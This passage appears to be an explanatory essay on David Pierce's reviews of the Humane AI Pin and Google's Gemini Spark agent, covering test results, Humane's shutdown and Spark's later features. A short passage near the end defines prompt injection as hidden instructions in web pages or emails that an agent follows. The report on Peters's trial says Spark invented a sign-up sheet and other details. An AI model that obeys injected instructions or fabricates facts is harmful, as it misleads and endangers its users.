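Pierce's failure rates are estimates, and his review includes no log of his attempts, but the faults were so large that this hardly matters. A pin that completed 90% of calls would have about a one in 600 chance of failing at least five times in ten calls. A defective unit could still explain the results, but other reviewers had similar trouble. Nolan (2025) reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* that the popular video reviewer Marques Brownlee also found the pin slow and unreliable, with terrible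 battery life.

### Reviewing what is in the box

The pin could not set timers or alarms, or read a calendar. Bongiorno told Pierce that a big summer update would add timers and calendar access, but he gave the pin no credit for this, citing The Verge's longstanding rule that "we review what's in the box, never the promise of future updates". The rule protects buyers, who have to pay now for features that may arrive late or never.

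Pierce described the problems to Humane before publishing and included its answers. Bongiorno said that overuse or a weak signal could make the pin warm. She said the restaurant failures could come from server problems or from AI models making things up, and would become rarer with time. In the part of their joint statement that Pierce printed, the founders did not dispute any of the faults. They called the launch "not the first chapter, but the first page" and promised new features and partners.

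Pierce thought the pin failed partly because users cannot see how it works, a weakness he saw in every AI product, including ChatGPT. People learn to use a phone by using it, because it shows its options as buttons and reacts as soon as they touch one. An AI assistant doesn't show them what they can ask or what happens when they ask it. Pierce compared using the pin to "wishing on a star". AI enthusiasts say nobody should need to know how the technology works, but Pierce replied that it was nowhere near reliable enough for that. His argument explains only some of the pin's failures, because outside the restaurant he knew exactly what to ask and the pin still could not do it.

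After the test, Pierce wanted such a device more than he had expected to. It had made him notice how often he picked up his phone for one small job and got distracted by TikTok or email. He wanted to send a text or save a reminder with a single tap, and he was "bullish on AI's long-term ability to do a lot of fiddly things". He hoped Humane would keep going and perhaps make a watch or smart glasses.

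In *Most of the time, nothing happens*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called Pierce's review the most "yikes" review he could recall, yet thought Pierce had been generous about the market for such a device. Siegler argued that the Apple Watch already met nearly all the needs Pierce had listed, and that some models cost less. This is a good objection to Pierce's optimism, since a job that is annoying on a phone may not need a new kind of gadget. Siegler noted that Pierce made the Apple Watch point himself at the end of the accompanying video.

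### What became of the pin

Humane hoped to sell 100,000 pins and sold about 10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP*. The Verge reported in August 2024 that daily returns were outpacing sales, and Humane cut the price that October, according to Peters's *Humane is shutting down the AI Pin and selling its remnants*. The returns are better evidence that Pierce was right than the weak sales are, because they came from people who had bought the pin despite the bad reviews. The weak sales do not prove he was right, since bad reviews probably helped cause them.

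HP (2025) announced on 18 February that it would pay $116 million for Humane's software platform, its patents and much of its staff. Investors had put $230 million into the company, which had reportedly sought as much as $1 billion from a buyer. HP did not take on the pin, and Humane was due to cut the devices off from its servers ten days after the announcement, ending calls, messages and AI answers. Functions that needed no connection, such as the battery indicator, would still work.

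Humane offered refunds only on pins it had shipped in the previous 90 days, so people who bought one at launch got about ten months of use and no refund. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* pointed out that US law is unclear about how long a company must support a connected device. Humane had added some features by then, but anyone who bought the pin expecting it to improve lost nearly all its functions, which is a stronger argument for The Verge's rule than a missing timer.

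HP built a new lab around Humane's team and named it HP IQ. In March, HP (2026) presented HP IQ as AI for office computers and other workplace devices, which is far from a replacement for the phone. However, CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* reported in September 2026 that Meta, Microsoft and other large companies were working on AI wearables and speakers.

### A weekend trip with Gemini Spark

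Google gave Pierce early access to Spark soon after introducing it in May 2026. The Verge published his article, *Gemini Spark is the most impressive and terrifying AI experience I've had*, on 2 June. It was a hands-on, a report based on a short trial and less complete than a full review.

Pierce tested trip planning because companies had been using it in AI demonstrations for four years. In his experience, AI could plan a trip only for people who wanted "the six most obvious things in any city". AIChief's *Gemini Spark*, a reworded version of his article, sets out the steps of the trial. He started with two smaller jobs and was happy with both results. Spark searched his Gmail for subscriptions he might cancel and put the unsubscribe links in a tidy document. It also searched his Google Docs for unfinished tasks.

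He then asked for a complete plan for a July weekend in Hershey, Pennsylvania, with his family and dog, including where to stay, where to eat and what to do. He deliberately left out some facts, such as his concert tickets for that Saturday night.

A few minutes later, Spark gave Pierce a Google Doc of several thousand words. The driving directions began at his home address, which he had not typed in. The hotel suggestions included pet fees. The schedule included the concert and a note that his tickets covered parking, which Pierce assumed came from a confirmation email. Spark used personal facts about his family that he had not supplied, as well as the dog's name, which he guessed it had found in messages from the vet. When he mentioned that more people were coming, Spark recommended an Airbnb instead of a hotel. It also emailed the plan to another member of the party, though in a tone better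 suited to a business colleague.

Spark failed when Pierce asked it to book the Airbnb. It got his permission to use websites on his behalf and opened the site, but Airbnb's security rules stopped it from logging in or paying. Spark found him several suitable places that were available that weekend and left him to book one himself.

Pierce expected to follow the plan almost exactly, but he found the experience invasive. Although he had known in principle how much Google held about him, watching a program search through that data and use it felt different. He concluded that an AI agent becomes more useful as people give it more of their personal data. This is true even for people who pay for the service. The need for personal data favours Google, which already has many people's emails, calendars, photos and searches, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still looking for ways to collect something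 similar.

The trial fits this conclusion but cannot prove it. Pierce compared Spark with AI trip planners he had tried before, which had less of his data but also ran on older models. To separate the two causes, he would have had to repeat the request with his personal data switched off. Some of the data clearly helped, since a plan that ignored the concert would have been wrong about Saturday night. The dog's name showed that Spark had found it but did not improve the plan. More data would not have helped with the booking, which needed Airbnb's consent.

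In 2024, Pierce complained that he could not see what the AI Pin was able to do. Spark posed a similar problem because he could not see what it had read. He had to guess where Spark got the dog's name, and he could not tell whether one detail of the schedule came from his data or was a lucky guess.

### Other trials of Spark

In a separate trial, published in The Verge on 1 June as *Gemini's new AI agent is about as good as Google's demo*, Jay Peters tried versions of the tasks that a Google executive had shown on stage. The best result came when Peters asked Spark to email a relative the household's average monthly grocery spending. Spark found the right spreadsheet, even though the file name did not include the word "budget", then worked out the average and drafted the message in Peters's style.

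Spark did worst on a request for help with a block party, which Peters was not actually planning. It made up a table of who would bring what, drafted an email that mentioned a nonexistent sign-up sheet, and produced some ugly slides. A third request, with several parts, took about four minutes and went fairly well, although Spark linked to the trailer of a television episode instead of the episode.

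These results support Pierce's conclusion about data. Spark did best when Peters's account contained the answer and worst when there was nothing to find and it invented details. Pierce asked about a real, documented trip, which was a fair test of what an owner would want but also suited Spark's strengths.

Peters was more doubtful than Pierce about whether Spark was worth having. Peters kept checking on it, which defeated much of the purpose of an assistant, and could have done every task without it, though more slowly. Spark was then available only through Google's AI Ultra plan, which started at $99.99 a month, and Peters did not think Spark alone justified the price. Google had given Peters free access for the test.

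In a trial from the end of May, Wired had Google's Gemini Spark plan a birthday party. Spark missed something obvious, according to the short description in *Hands-on with Google's Gemini Spark*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel.

Pierce's trial is good evidence that Spark can produce an excellent plan, but weak evidence of how often it will. The first three jobs he gave it went well, and then the booking failed. An agent that fails a third of the time would still get three jobs in a row right about 30% of the time. The AI Pin was easier to judge because Pierce used it for many days and it kept failing. A product that usually works needs a much longer test to reveal rare but serious mistakes.

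Security is even harder for one reviewer to test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 20 May that many people would soon feed very sensitive data through Spark. He hoped Google had made it "bullet-proof", because otherwise he saw it as a leading candidate for the first great disaster in agent security. A successful weekend plan doesn't show how Spark would handle prompt injection, a known attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to follow.

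### How Spark has changed since June

Some of the reviewers' findings soon went out of date. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists new features almost every week from mid-June to mid-July, including connections to OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Instacart for groceries. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Gemini Spark is no longer restricted to Google's priciest Ultra tier* that Google began offering Spark on 16 July to US subscribers on its Pro plan, which costs $20 a month. That is about 80% less than the price Peters had objected to six weeks earlier.

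Google also worked on the step where Spark had failed in Pierce's trial. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that, from 30 July, US users could let Spark use their saved passwords and logged-in accounts in the Chrome browser. Spark could then research flights and start a booking, but it handed the task back to the user for payment. The announcement did not mention Airbnb, so Pierce's exact request might still fail. In October, Google began integrating Spark into the main Gemini chat, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*.

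The trade-off that worried Pierce has grown with these features, because an agent with someone's passwords can do more for them but also more damage. Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* advises people not to give Spark tasks they consider sensitive. It also warns that they may be unable to stop a mistake if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

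The Verge's rule suits gadgets better than software like this. Pierce's review of the AI Pin stayed useful for as long as Humane sold the device, while his account of Spark's abilities needed updating within two months. The rule is still right about what people should pay for, but reviewers of AI agents need to date their verdicts and retest the products before long.

### Pierce on the benefits and risks of AI

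Pierce's hopes for AI are fairly modest. In both trials he wanted help with everyday chores such as sending a text or planning a weekend. In 2024 he doubted that AI was reliable enough to use. The products had improved by 2026, but he was uneasy about the information AI needed to be so useful.

A month after calling Spark terrifying, he told Platformer that AI was "just software". The two remarks can be reconciled, because he was frightened by how much Google knew about him and how freely Spark used that information, which would be unsettling in any software. His judgments here concern usefulness, reliability and privacy rather than catastrophic risk or regulation.

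TC Sottek, one of Pierce's colleagues, thought even these were the wrong questions. Sottek's *As AI gets better, it reveals an empty promise*, published in The Verge on 3 June, responded to both Verge trials and summed up their shared finding as "It's so effective that it's scary". That summary fits Pierce better than Peters, who had found Spark impressive but unreliable. Sottek was more worried that the industry was chasing a kind of productivity that "completely misses what needs to be fixed in our world", and questioned whether planning a good weekend was a problem worth so much effort.
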